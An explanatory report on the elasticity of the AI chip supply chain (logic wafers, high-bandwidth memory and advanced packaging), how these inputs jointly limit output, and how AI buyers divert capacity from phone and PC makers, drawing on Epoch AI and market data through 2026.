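# Elasticity of the semiconductor supply chain and its bearing on AI compute forecasts

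## What elasticity means and how an AI chip is made

The semiconductor supply chain is the sequence of companies, factories and machines that turns a chip design into a working chip. Its elasticity is how much its output rises when buyers pay more. This has become important because companies now buy specialised processors by the million to train and run artificial intelligence.

Those processors supply computing power, or compute, which is one of the main inputs to any new AI model. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, chips and the computing time to run them account for 54 to 62 percent of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists. People who forecast AI progress therefore devote much of their effort to forecasting compute. Some start from the money buyers plan to spend,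 others from the number of chips factories can make. Converting between the two requires knowing how many chips a given sum will buy, which depends on elasticity.

The elasticity of the chip supply describes how much more compute AI buyers get, and how soon, when they offer more money. If factories have spare capacity, twice the money buys twice as many chips, but if every factory is already full, it buys the same number at double the price. A forecaster who wrongly assumes spare capacity in the second case will overstate the year's new compute by a factor of two.

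### Three elasticities

The price elasticity of supply is the percentage by which output rises when the price goes up by one percent, over a stated period. In an example from Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Elasticity of Supply*, cocoa growers supply 3 percent more when the price rises by 10 percent, so the elasticity is 0.3. The chapter's extremes are Picasso paintings, which have an elasticity of zero because no more can be made at any price, and toothpicks, whose supply is very elastic because a slightly higher price is enough for producers to mill a few more trees.

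The effect of doubling a budget depends heavily on the elasticity. With an elasticity of zero, the price doubles and the quantity doesn't change. With cocoa's 0.3, buyers get about 17 percent more and pay about 70 percent more per unit (1.17 times 1.70 is roughly 2). With an elasticity of 1, price and quantity each rise by about 41 percent. These examples are illustrations, not estimates for chips, and they assume constant elasticity over the whole range.

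For large changes, the elasticity also depends on how the percentages are calculated. In one of the textbook's supply curves, output rises from 80 to 170 units as the price rises from $40 to $50. Measured from the starting point, quantity rises 112.5 percent and price rises 25 percent, an elasticity of 4.5. The midpoint method, which the textbook recommends, divides each change by the average of the old and new values and gives about 3.2 for the same two points. The difference hardly matters for a price change of a few percent, but it does matter for the doublings in AI forecasts.

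Supply is elastic if the cost of each extra unit rises slowly as output grows, and inelastic if it rises quickly. An industry that buys little of the world's wood can double in size without moving the price of wood, but housebuilding uses too much wood to do the same. For the same reason, local supply is more elastic than global supply. Tanker trucks can bring more oil to Austin, Texas, at about the going price, but when the whole world wants more oil, there is nowhere else to get it. A single AI company is like Austin, since it can double its chip order by outbidding a rival, while all the AI companies together are more like the whole world.

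The price elasticity of demand is the percentage fall in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent, written here as a positive number. If the price of memory rises by 10 percent and phone makers buy 5 percent less of it, their elasticity is 0.5. When elasticity is below 1, a price increase raises total spending (by 4.5 percent in this example), so spending on chips can rise even as buyers purchase fewer of them.

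The third measure, the elasticity of substitution, is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs divided by the percentage change in their relative price. John Hicks and Joan Robinson introduced it independently in 1932 and 1933. If one input becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to another and producers shift the ratio by 10 percent in response, the elasticity is 1. (The strict definition, as HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution* explains, uses the rate at which one input can replace the other without changing output, which matches relative prices when a firm minimises its costs.) An infinite elasticity means the inputs are perfect substitutes, while zero means each unit of output needs a fixed amount of every input. The elasticity for a finished chip design is very close to zero. Nvidia's B300 processor carries 288 gigabytes of memory whatever memory costs, though the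 designers of its successors can choose a different amount.

### Weeks, months and years

These numbers mean little without a time period. The English economist Alfred Marshall used fish as an example in *Principles of Economics* (1890). Suppose a cattle disease makes people switch from meat to fish for a few years. On any given day, supply is whatever the boats have landed. Over a year or two, good wages keep sailors in their fishing villages, and owners send out old boats and vessels not built for fishing. Fish costs more than before because these are inefficient ways to catch it. Over a longer period, shipyards build proper boats and young people learn the trade, and if fish remain plentiful, the price can settle below its original level.

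AI chips have the same three horizons. Within weeks, supply is limited to finished stock, and there is little of it. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, held finished goods worth $8.8 billion at manufacturing cost in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its dataset on chip components assumes that data-centre processors make up 70 to 80 percent of that. The same dataset puts the components that went into Nvidia's AI chips in the last quarter of 2025 at $13.4 billion, so the finished stock came to about six weeks of production. Part of that stock wasn't really available. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s, an older chip, in stock at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks they were probably being held pending permission to ship them to China.

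Within months, factories can run closer to full capacity and switch lines from phone or PC chips to AI chips. The extra output is still delayed by manufacturing time, which AI Impacts (2023), a research project on the future of AI, puts at about three months for a graphics processor. AI Impacts concludes that short-run supply is highly inelastic. New factories can add to the total only over several years.

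Marshall warned against drawing hard lines between these periods, partly because different inputs adjust at different speeds. Printers in his day could buy type and presses much faster than they could train compositors. A chip needs inputs from several industries that also adjust at different speeds, so the short run for memory can end at a different time from the short run for processors.

One of his footnotes fits AI better than the fish example does. Looking at the wartime prices of saltpetre, hemp and iron, he noted that when demand keeps rising quickly, the price can stay high for years because supply never catches up. Demand that grows at a pace supply can match may lower the price instead. Demand for AI chips has so far outpaced supply. Leaders at most of the major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get, even though Epoch AI estimates that the computing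 capacity chip designers add each quarter has been doubling about every nine months since 2024.

Marshall treated the growth of knowledge as a slow force that changes prices from one generation to the next, but in AI hardware it changes them within a single investment cycle. Performance per dollar has roughly doubled every two and a half years since the early 2010s, so buyers can get more compute from the same number of silicon wafers without any supply response in the economist's sense. An estimate of elasticity has to separate these engineering gains from the increases in supply that higher prices cause.

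### One chip from design to server

The B300, Nvidia's main AI chip at the end of 2025, is a good example of how AI chips are made. Nvidia designs the chip but owns no factory that could make it. The other big designers work in much the same way. AMD sells AI chips to outside customers, while Google and Amazon design chips mostly for their own data centres, with engineering help from firms such as Broadcom (for Google) and Marvell and Alchip (for Amazon). Huawei also designs its own chips, but relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls cut it off from the usual one.

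AI chips are usually made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced processors. It starts with a logic wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across, and builds up the circuits that will do the arithmetic. To print the finest patterns, it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia's B300 uses a version of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, a generation behind the 3-nanometre one, and a wafer of that family costs between $16,000 and $20,000. Each wafer yields dozens of usable dies, the individual rectangles of circuitry, but many others are defective and discarded. Epoch AI estimates that yields for advanced processes are typically 50 to 85 percent, and lower for large dies than for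 small ones.

An AI processor can do arithmetic much faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacked DRAM chips, and DRAM is the standard working memory of phones and computers. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. It is the most expensive part of an AI chip, and in late 2025 it was probably also the scarcest.

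The memory makers ship their stacks to TSMC for advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), sets the dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin connecting layer called an interposer. If packaging fails, the good dies and memory in the package are lost too. The mature version of CoWoS has a success rate of 95 to 99 percent, and Epoch AI assumes a somewhat lower rate for the newer version used in the B300. Other companies are taking on more of this stage. In November 2026, the German technology site Hardwareluxx reported in *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* that Nvidia was expanding packaging capacity with Amkor and SPIL, and the supply of the underlying substrates with Kinsus.

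A packaged chip has to be built into a server before it can be used. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, from its accounts for fiscal 2026, lists distributors and original design manufacturers among its direct customers. Original design manufacturers are contract firms, largely Taiwanese, that build servers for others; Foxconn and Quanta are the best known. They add the host processors, networking and cooling. The servers then go to cloud companies and AI developers, whose data centres need around 1,000 watts for each chip. This last stage can be quick. Nvidia's biggest cloud customers got systems with its newest platform, Vera Rubin, running in about a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

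Epoch AI, in estimating how much of the world's 2025 component supply went into AI chips, put logic die production about 16 weeks before shipment and packaging about 8 weeks before. HBM must be available when packaging begins, so it has to be ready at least 8 weeks before shipment. A chip shipped on December 31 would have used logic capacity in early September and packaging and memory in early November.

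The logic figure is the least certain. Epoch AI's methodology for its components dataset gives 10 weeks, with a range of 8 to 14, while the *FAQ* for the same dataset gives 12. The figures may differ partly because they cover different steps. The 10-week lag starts when the wafer is complete, so it excludes the wafer's time in the factory. It is consistent with the later steps, which take one to four weeks for testing and cutting, then about eight for packaging, assembly and final tests. In a yearly forecast, the choice between 10 and 16 weeks mainly affects which year some of the output falls in.

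All of these lags apply to buyers who already have a place in the queue, and buyers now commit money well in advance to secure one. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $119 billion two quarters earlier, and that the company attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts. Nvidia expects $203 billion of the total to fall due in its fiscal 2028, which runs to January 2028. Much of the spending it agreed to in 2026 will therefore become compute in 2027 or later.

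### New chips and the installed stock

Forecasts of compute can refer to the flow of chips, which is what factories produce in a year, or to the stock, which is all the chips in working order at a given moment. Supply elasticity applies to the flow, but what AI developers can train and run depends on the stock.

By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips in total. One new chip can do the work of many old ones, so analysts convert counts into equivalents of a reference chip, usually Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Nvidia had about half of the 20 million units but more than 66 percent of the computing capacity. Old chips go out of use slowly. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, and chips stay in wide use for other work after that.

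In an industry growing this fast, most installed chips are new. If quarterly additions double every nine months, and have long done so, the last four quarters account for about 60 percent of the installed stock (ignoring retirements). A year in which factories made twice as many chips as expected would therefore leave the stock only about 60 percent larger than expected.

By the same arithmetic, doubling the budget raises the compute available at the end of the year by less than it raises the year's supply of chips. With an elasticity of 1, the year's chips increase by 41 percent but the available compute by only about 25 percent. With cocoa's elasticity of 0.3, the increases are 17 percent and about 10 percent. Both compute figures are upper limits if the money arrives without warning on 1 January, because with a 16-week lag the first extra chips would not ship until late April.

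## How logic, memory and packaging together limit output

Because the inputs to an AI chip can't replace one another (economists call this fixed proportions), the number of chips the industry can make in a given period is the smallest of three numbers:

- the logic wafers available, times the number of chips each wafer can supply with working dies
- the HBM available, divided by the HBM in each chip
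- the packaging wafers available, times the number of chips that fit on each

Suppose there are enough logic wafers for 15 million chips, enough memory for 6 million and enough packaging for 7 million. The industry can make 6 million chips. If TSMC makes 50 percent more logic wafers, output is still 6 million and the extra wafers go into storage. If the memory makers expand by 50 percent instead, there is enough memory for 9 million chips but still only enough packaging for 7 million, so a 50 percent increase in the scarcest input raises output by only 17 percent.

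*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) calculates that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 would be enough for about 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin processors, the successors to the B300. But each Rubin would also need packaging and 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). On the paper's figures, the memory for all 700,000 would equal about 5 percent of the year's HBM demand, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three HBM makers were effectively sold out.

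Better packaging yields can raise output whether logic, memory or packaging is scarcest, because a failed package wastes all three. If the yield rises from 90 to 95 percent, the same supply of memory is enough for almost 6 percent more working chips.

### Combining the elasticities

Over more than a few weeks, higher prices increase the supply of each input. The elasticity of chip supply depends on how much the price of a whole chip must rise to increase output by one percent.

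With fixed proportions, one percent more chips takes one percent more of every input. If an input has a supply elasticity of *e*, its price must rise by 1/*e* percent to bring out that extra one percent. This raises the cost of a chip by 1/*e* percent times *s*, the input's share of the total cost. Adding up the three inputs gives the percentage increase in the chip's price, which is one divided by the combined elasticity *E*:

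1/*E* = *s*₁/*e*₁ + *s*₂/*e*₂ + *s*₃/*e*₃

The table shows an illustrative calculation. The cost shares are rounded from estimates for late 2025, with the cost of minor parts spread over the three inputs. The elasticities are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for these inputs.

| Input | Cost share | Assumed elasticity | Price rise for 1% more | Effect on chip cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
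| Memory | 0.65 | 0.2 | 5% | 3.25% |
| Logic | 0.15 | 4 | 0.25% | 0.04% |
| Packaging | 0.20 | 0.5 | 2% | 0.40% |
| Whole chip | 1.00 | | | 3.69% |

The combined elasticity is 1 divided by 3.69, or about 0.27. A forecaster who averaged the three elasticities by cost share would get 0.83, about three times the correct value. Almost all the increase in cost comes from memory. The combined elasticity would still be 0.27 if logic wafers were unlimited at a constant price. Doubling the elasticity of memory to 0.4 would raise it to 0.48.

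In this example, doubling the budget buys about 15 percent more chips, or 25 percent more with the higher memory elasticity. The formula is exact only for small changes. As the budget doubles, memory's share of the cost grows from 65 to 76 percent, and the supply of chips becomes less elastic.

The rule of the smallest number is the extreme case of the formula. If the supply of an input can't grow at all, its elasticity is zero, and so is the finished chip's, even if that input is only one percent of the cost. An input with plenty of spare capacity has a nearly infinite elasticity, so it adds almost nothing to the sum.

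The formula assumes competitive pricing, in which chips sell for what their inputs cost. Nvidia's chips sell for far more. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8 percent in the quarter to October 2026, Tom's Hardware reported. If Nvidia keeps the same percentage margin when its costs rise, the price of a chip rises in proportion and the elasticity is still 0.27. If it keeps the same margin in dollars, and components make up a quarter of the price, a 3.7 percent increase in their cost adds 0.9 percent to the price of a chip, and the elasticity with respect to the chip price is about 1.1. Nvidia could also respond to strong demand by raising its prices without paying suppliers more, in which case buyers would spend more and get no extra chips.

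The recipe also has to stay fixed, which is less realistic over several years, as new designs replace old ones.

Marshall studied a related problem, how far demand for one input falls when its price rises. St John (2025), in *Elasticity of Demand for Factor Inputs*, sets out his four conditions for a small fall: the input has no good substitute, demand for the finished product is inelastic, the supply of the other inputs is inelastic, and the input is a small part of total cost. (The last condition can fail if producers can easily swap inputs, but this can't happen with fixed proportions, as the economics blog dallaswood (2017) points out.)

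In November 2026, Centrum.cz's *TSMC zdraží pouzdření CoWoS o 20 %*, citing China Times, reported that prices for CoWoS packaging could rise by up to 20 percent. Packaging made up only 15 percent of the cost of a chip's components in late 2025, so a 20 percent increase would add about 3 percent to that cost, which is unlikely to put off many buyers. A 20 percent increase in memory prices would add four times as much.

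### Epoch AI's component study

Epoch AI has made the most detailed public estimates of how much of each input goes into AI chips. Its study compares the components used in Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips in 2024 and 2025 with the world's supply.

Epoch AI estimates the supply of each component from different data. For logic, it divides TSMC's published revenue from each process by an assumed price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, $8.0 billion of 3-nanometre revenue at $20,000 a wafer gives about 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI then scales this up to include TSMC's few competitors. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI interpolates linearly between analysts' year-end estimates. It measures HBM in dollars, using Micron's figures for the whole market, which were about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

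To estimate demand, Epoch AI starts with its estimates of chip sales and adds chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not sold. These include 600,000 to 700,000 Nvidia H20s that new US export restrictions left unsold in April 2025. It then multiplies the number of chips by the number of components in each, allowing for defective dies and failed packages.

Epoch AI also has to match each chip with supply from the period when its components were made. In an annual version of the study, which uses the 16-week lag for logic, Epoch AI compares 2025's chips with one third of 2024's wafer output plus two thirds of 2025's. In the quarterly version, it assigns two thirds of the memory and packaging in a quarter's chips to the previous quarter. Without this adjustment, Epoch AI would compare chips with the larger capacity of a later period and understate AI's share.

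Most of these numbers are uncertain, so Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation. It repeatedly picks a random value for each wafer price, yield and lag from a range of plausible values and calculates the shares. The annual version uses triangular distributions, in which values near the middle estimate are the most likely. For the quarterly data, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* reports the median of 10,000 draws and the range that contains the middle 90 percent.

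In the annual version, the four designers used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025 but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. The quarterly version, shown in the table, gives slightly lower shares.

| Component | Spending in 2024 | Spending in 2025 | Share of world supply in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion | about 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion | about 87% |
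| Advanced logic | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion | about 10% |
| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion | not estimated |
| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion | |

HBM accounted for almost two thirds of the increase in spending. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component costs rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. Epoch's range for the late 2025 share is 54 to 73 percent, which assumes that every cost estimate is off in the least favourable direction. These figures cover only the chips, not servers, networking or cooling.

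The study's main weakness is that companies don't publish sales or inventories for individual chips. Epoch AI infers sales from the revenue of whole divisions and has to guess how much of Nvidia's raw-materials inventory is memory. The annual version leaves out Google's and Amazon's inventories, so it probably underestimates their use of components.

The HBM share is also sensitive to the assumed price of memory, because the market size comes from a separate source. If Epoch AI's price per gigabyte is 10 percent too high, its estimate of 97 percent for the last quarter of 2025 should be about 88 percent. Epoch AI is more confident in its annual figures, which are close to those of several outside analysts. Its estimates of TSMC's 3-nanometre output are 4 to 13 percent higher than those of the research firm SemiAnalysis, depending on the quarter. Epoch AI estimates 81,000 packaging wafers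 for Google's chips in 2025, while JP Morgan estimates 96,000, though JP Morgan's total may include other companies' chips.

The share of an input that AI companies already use determines how much more they could gain by outbidding other buyers. With 10 percent of advanced logic, they could double their supply by taking a ninth of everyone else's, but with 90 percent of finished HBM, taking all the rest would give them only 11 percent more. A high share doesn't prove that an input is scarce, because AI chips would use most of the world's HBM even in a glut, when hardly anything else needs it. Epoch AI also relies on suppliers' statements that they were sold out as evidence that HBM and packaging were holding back output.

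### How the bottleneck has moved

Packaging was the first of the three to run short. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98 percent of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity quickly, and the designers' share fell to 84 percent by the end of 2025.

By then memory had become the bottleneck. The designers' share of HBM rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97 percent in the last quarter of 2025. New US export controls had shut out most Chinese buyers, and newer chips needed far more memory. A B300 carries 3.6 times as much as an H100. More packaging capacity had let the industry make more chips until it ran out of HBM.

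Logic was easier to get in those years because AI companies could outbid phone and PC makers for wafers. That began to change in 2026, when all the main AI chip families were moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. In March, Chiam and colleagues described 3-nanometre wafers as one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest, with memory next and packaging easing. They also observed that TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the wafer supply it expects, since any more would be pointless. There may therefore be little spare packaging capacity if wafer supply is better than expected.

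By late 2026 all three inputs were scarce. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of packaging and of both of TSMC's newest processes. Earlier reports had been more optimistic about packaging. In April, *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026), by the market research firm TrendForce, forecast that the shortage would ease slightly by 2027, and in July TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* described it as already easing. But in November, Centrum.cz reported that customers had to wait eight months for CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging.

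Rising prices reflect how scarce memory has become. TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise 122 percent in 2027, from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit (Sean, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*, 2026). Part of the increase comes from a shift to HBM4, a newer and more expensive generation, but the price of HBM4 itself is also expected to rise, from $2.05 to between $3 and $5.50 (IT之家, *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌*, 2026). If the average HBM price rose that much and nothing else changed, the components of a typical late-2025 chip would cost about 77 percent more, and memory would make up 79 percent of their total cost.

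SK Hynix expects memory demand to exceed capacity until 2030 and has already signed long-term contracts for more than half of its planned output in 2027 and 2028, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026).

Price is a poorer guide to the shortage of logic wafers, because TSMC decides how many each customer gets instead of selling them to the highest bidder. Mint's *‘No more wafers’* reported that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, joked to an audience of customers on 4 December 2026 that he had no more wafers to share. A few minutes later, AMD's chief executive went on stage and asked him for more. The evidence doesn't settle whether logic or memory is now the tighter limit for the industry as a whole.

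The input that limits output may differ between companies. TrendForce found that Nvidia had reserved wafers, packaging and memory early, while Google was slower to secure some critical components and couldn't grow as fast as demand allowed. If one company has spare wafers and another has spare memory, the industry will make fewer chips than its total supplies would allow.

Shortages outside logic, memory and packaging can also limit output. Broadcom is short of optical components and circuit boards, and EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) notes that such shortages can hold back finished chips even when there is enough silicon.

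At the December event, Wei blamed the wafer shortage on equipment makers, including ASML, for delivering too few machines. The equipment makers are themselves short of memory, capacitors and power-management chips, according to *台積電董座魏哲家：沒有多餘晶圓了* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. A memory shortage therefore also makes the supply of logic less elastic, which the combined-elasticity formula does not capture because it treats the supply of each input as independent.

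## Bidding capacity away from phones, PCs and other buyers

When factories can't increase output, AI companies can still get more chips by outbidding the makers of phones, PCs and other products for capacity. How much AI companies gain depends on how much capacity those makers still hold and how readily they give it up as its price rises.

The residual supply elasticity is the percentage by which the supply available to one group of buyers grows when the price rises by 1 percent. It combines the total supply elasticity with the other buyers' demand elasticity. Suppose factories make 100 wafers a week, AI companies buy 12 of them, and the price rises by 1 percent. With a total supply elasticity of 0.1, factories make 0.1 more wafers. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, the other buyers take 0.5 percent less than their usual 88, which frees 0.44 wafers. AI companies get both amounts, so their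 supply grows by 0.54 wafers, or 4.5 percent.

In general, if *s* is AI's share of purchases, *E* the elasticity of total supply and *D* the other buyers' elasticity of demand:

residual supply elasticity = *E*/*s* + ((1 − *s*)/*s*) × *D*

The first term comes from new output and the second from diversion. The table uses the same assumed elasticities for three values of AI's share. Its last two columns allow for that share growing as AI companies buy more.

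| AI's share | From new output | From other buyers | Residual elasticity | Extra wafers if the AI budget doubles | Price rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.83 | 3.67 | 4.5 | 70% | 17% |
| 60% | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 23% | 63% |
| 86% | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 11% | 80% |

The more capacity AI companies bid away from other buyers, the less remains to divert. With these elasticities, diversion adds less supply than new output does once AI's share passes 80 percent.

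The result also depends on which buyers count as rivals. An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* estimated that AI chips took less than 0.2 percent of the world's wafer starts in 2024. Putting that share into the formula gives a meaningless elasticity of about 300, because most of the world's wafers go through older factories that can't make AI processors. The share has to be a share of the capacity that can switch to AI chips within the period being forecast.

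### Three-nanometre wafers

The shares in the table are estimates for real markets. Epoch AI's annual estimate is that AI processors used about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic in 2025. For TSMC's 3-nanometre process alone, Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60 percent of output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. The two sources measure different things, so the elasticity did not fall from 4.5 to 0.5 in a single year. Epoch AI's estimate covers several processes and counts only the AI processors themselves, while the 3-nanometre figures include the host processors and networking chips in AI servers.

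If 3-nanometre output stayed the same, raising AI companies' share from 60 to 86 percent would give them 43 percent more wafers and leave everyone else with 65 percent fewer. The actual loss to other buyers should be smaller, since TSMC is adding capacity. Some phone designers were also already planning to move to the 2-nanometre process, although Chiam and colleagues think the shortage is making them move sooner. They will compete with AI companies for 2-nanometre wafers too, because part of AMD's next AI chip uses that process.

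Phones have the largest remaining supply of 3-nanometre wafers that could be moved to AI, with about 437,000 planned for 2026. Moving 5 percent of them would be enough for roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's Rubins or 300,000 of Google's TPU v7 chips, if memory and packaging were available. Moving 25 percent would be enough for about 1.5 million TPUs.

Phone makers may give up wafers even if TSMC doesn't charge them more. A phone needs both a processor and memory, so when memory becomes expensive, phone makers sell fewer phones and need fewer processors. Chiam and colleagues expected AI companies to gain wafers this way in 2026.

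However, the phones disappearing from the market are mostly cheap ones, while 3-nanometre processors go mainly into expensive ones, such as iPhones. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei acknowledged that memory prices had weakened the phone and PC markets, but said that high-end phones were doing better, which benefited TSMC.

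Smartphone chips fell from 26 percent of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 21 percent in the third, but smartphone revenue grew in dollars. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports that it rose 10 percent in the third quarter, which puts it about 5 percent above the first quarter. Revenue is an imperfect guide to wafer volume, because newer processes cost more per wafer and phone launches are seasonal. Still, most of AI's growth at TSMC during 2026 seems to have added to the phone business rather than displaced it.

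Accounts differ on whether TSMC favors AI companies. Chiam and colleagues write that AI companies are getting clear priority over consumer electronics, but Wei told analysts in April that TSMC doesn't "play favorites". According to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, some customers have reportedly offered twice the normal price to secure supply.

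### Converting production lines

AI companies can also draw on capacity outside the 3-nanometre lines. In July 2025, TSMC (2025) told analysts that its 7-, 5-, 3- and 2-nanometre processes share 85 to 90 percent of their tools. Its factories are in large clusters, which makes it easier to shift work between them.

The smallest change is switching a production line between versions of the same process. IFP explains that TSMC can do this for its 5-nanometre process by changing settings such as temperature and pressure, without replacing the main tools. Factories can also share the work on a wafer, because chips are built up in layers. Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC is moving some of the 3-nanometre layers to other factories. A full conversion permanently reassigns 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre production. The 10 to 15 percent of tools that the two processes don't share presumably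 have to be bought or moved from elsewhere.

TSMC was still converting 5-nanometre tools in July 2026, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). This doesn't necessarily take capacity from phone or PC makers, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the B300, also use the 5-nanometre family. Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026. A converted line may therefore make fewer of one AI chip and more of another. The industry gains some compute because newer chips provide more compute per wafer, but it gains much less than if the line had been making phone processors.

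Diversion is clearer at older factories. TSMC plans to wind down two that use smaller wafers, one of which focuses on gallium nitride chips, and use the space to support leading-edge production.

### Turning ordinary memory into HBM

AI chips already use most of the finished HBM, so AI companies compete with other buyers for the DRAM wafers that memory makers can turn into either HBM or ordinary memory. A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, and Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4. Phone and PC makers therefore have to give up three or four gigabytes for AI companies to gain one.

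Diverting DRAM capacity from consumer devices to HBM would yield fewer gigabytes than the devices would have used. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25 percent fall in consumer device shipments would free about 7 percent of the world's DRAM, equal to nearly 80 percent of HBM demand in 2026. If memory makers used the freed wafers for HBM, they would get only a quarter to a third as many gigabytes, or 20 to 27 percent of that demand.

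A 10 percent fall in shipments would free about 3 percent of DRAM. At a four-to-one ratio of DRAM to HBM, that would make enough HBM for roughly 1.2 million Rubins. AI companies can't count on all of this being extra supply, because memory makers had probably already planned for a fall of 10 to 15 percent.

Memory makers also need a reason to switch. HBM used to be much more profitable than ordinary DRAM, but by March 2026 the shortage had pushed margins on ordinary DRAM close to those on HBM contracts, or above them. Buyers who wanted more HBM would have to pay more than their contracts specified. TrendForce's forecast of a sharp rise in HBM prices in 2027 is consistent with that.

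Some of the competition comes from AI companies themselves, because their servers also need ordinary DRAM. Nvidia's newest host processor, Vera, comes with 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as its predecessor. Diverting a wafer to HBM may therefore leave less ordinary DRAM for the servers that AI chips go into.

### The 2026 memory shortage

DRAM prices rose by an average of 47 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026), an article on the market research firm IDC's forecasts. TrendForce forecast a further rise of 13 to 18 percent for the third quarter, according to TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026). For the fourth quarter, it forecast a rise of 10 to 15 percent for ordinary DRAM, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). If those forecasts are right, prices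 will have almost doubled in nine months. TrendForce expects much smaller increases in 2027, falling to between 0 and 5 percent a quarter in the second half, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

Sales of phones and PCs have fallen sharply. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) blames memory costs for the largest quarterly fall in phone shipments on record. Leon's *Global Smartphone Shipments Are Heading for a Record Drop in 2026* reports that Counterpoint, another research firm, agrees with IDC about 2026 but expects a milder 2027.

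| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped (IDC) | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Phones shipped (Counterpoint) | 1.26 billion | 1.08 billion | 1.02 billion |
| PCs shipped (IDC) | about 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |
| Average phone price (IDC) | about $455 | $586 | $682 |

IDC's forecast for 2027 is about 25 percent below the 2025 level for phones and 23 percent below it for PCs. These declines are close to the more severe one that Chiam and colleagues considered, which was well beyond what they expected for 2026.

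Suppliers shipped less phone memory in the third quarter while its price kept rising, according to TrendForce data in Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026). If phone sales were falling only because consumers wanted fewer phones, memory prices would normally fall too. Lower shipments at rising prices are consistent with memory makers moving capacity to better-paying customers, and 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, reports that they are moving it to servers.

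Makers of graphics cards for games are losing memory supply too. Nvidia reportedly planned to cut production of some gaming processors by 30 to 40 percent and to release no new ones in 2026, which IFP says would be the first year without a new model in nearly three decades. Micron has closed Crucial, its consumer memory brand. Some customers that the big three memory makers no longer serve have turned to smaller Taiwanese suppliers. One of those suppliers, Nanya, increased its revenue by 60 percent in one quarter, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*.

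The 2026 figures suggest that the assumed demand elasticity of 0.5 is too high for memory. If prices doubled and the other buyers used 14 percent less memory, in line with the fall in phone and PC shipments, their elasticity would be about 0.2. This is a rough illustration, since manufacturers have also put less memory in each device, which would raise the figure, and prices had already risen steeply before 2026, which would lower it. With an elasticity of 0.2, the residual elasticities in the first table would fall from 4.5, 0.5 and 0.2 to 2.3, 0.3 and 0.15.

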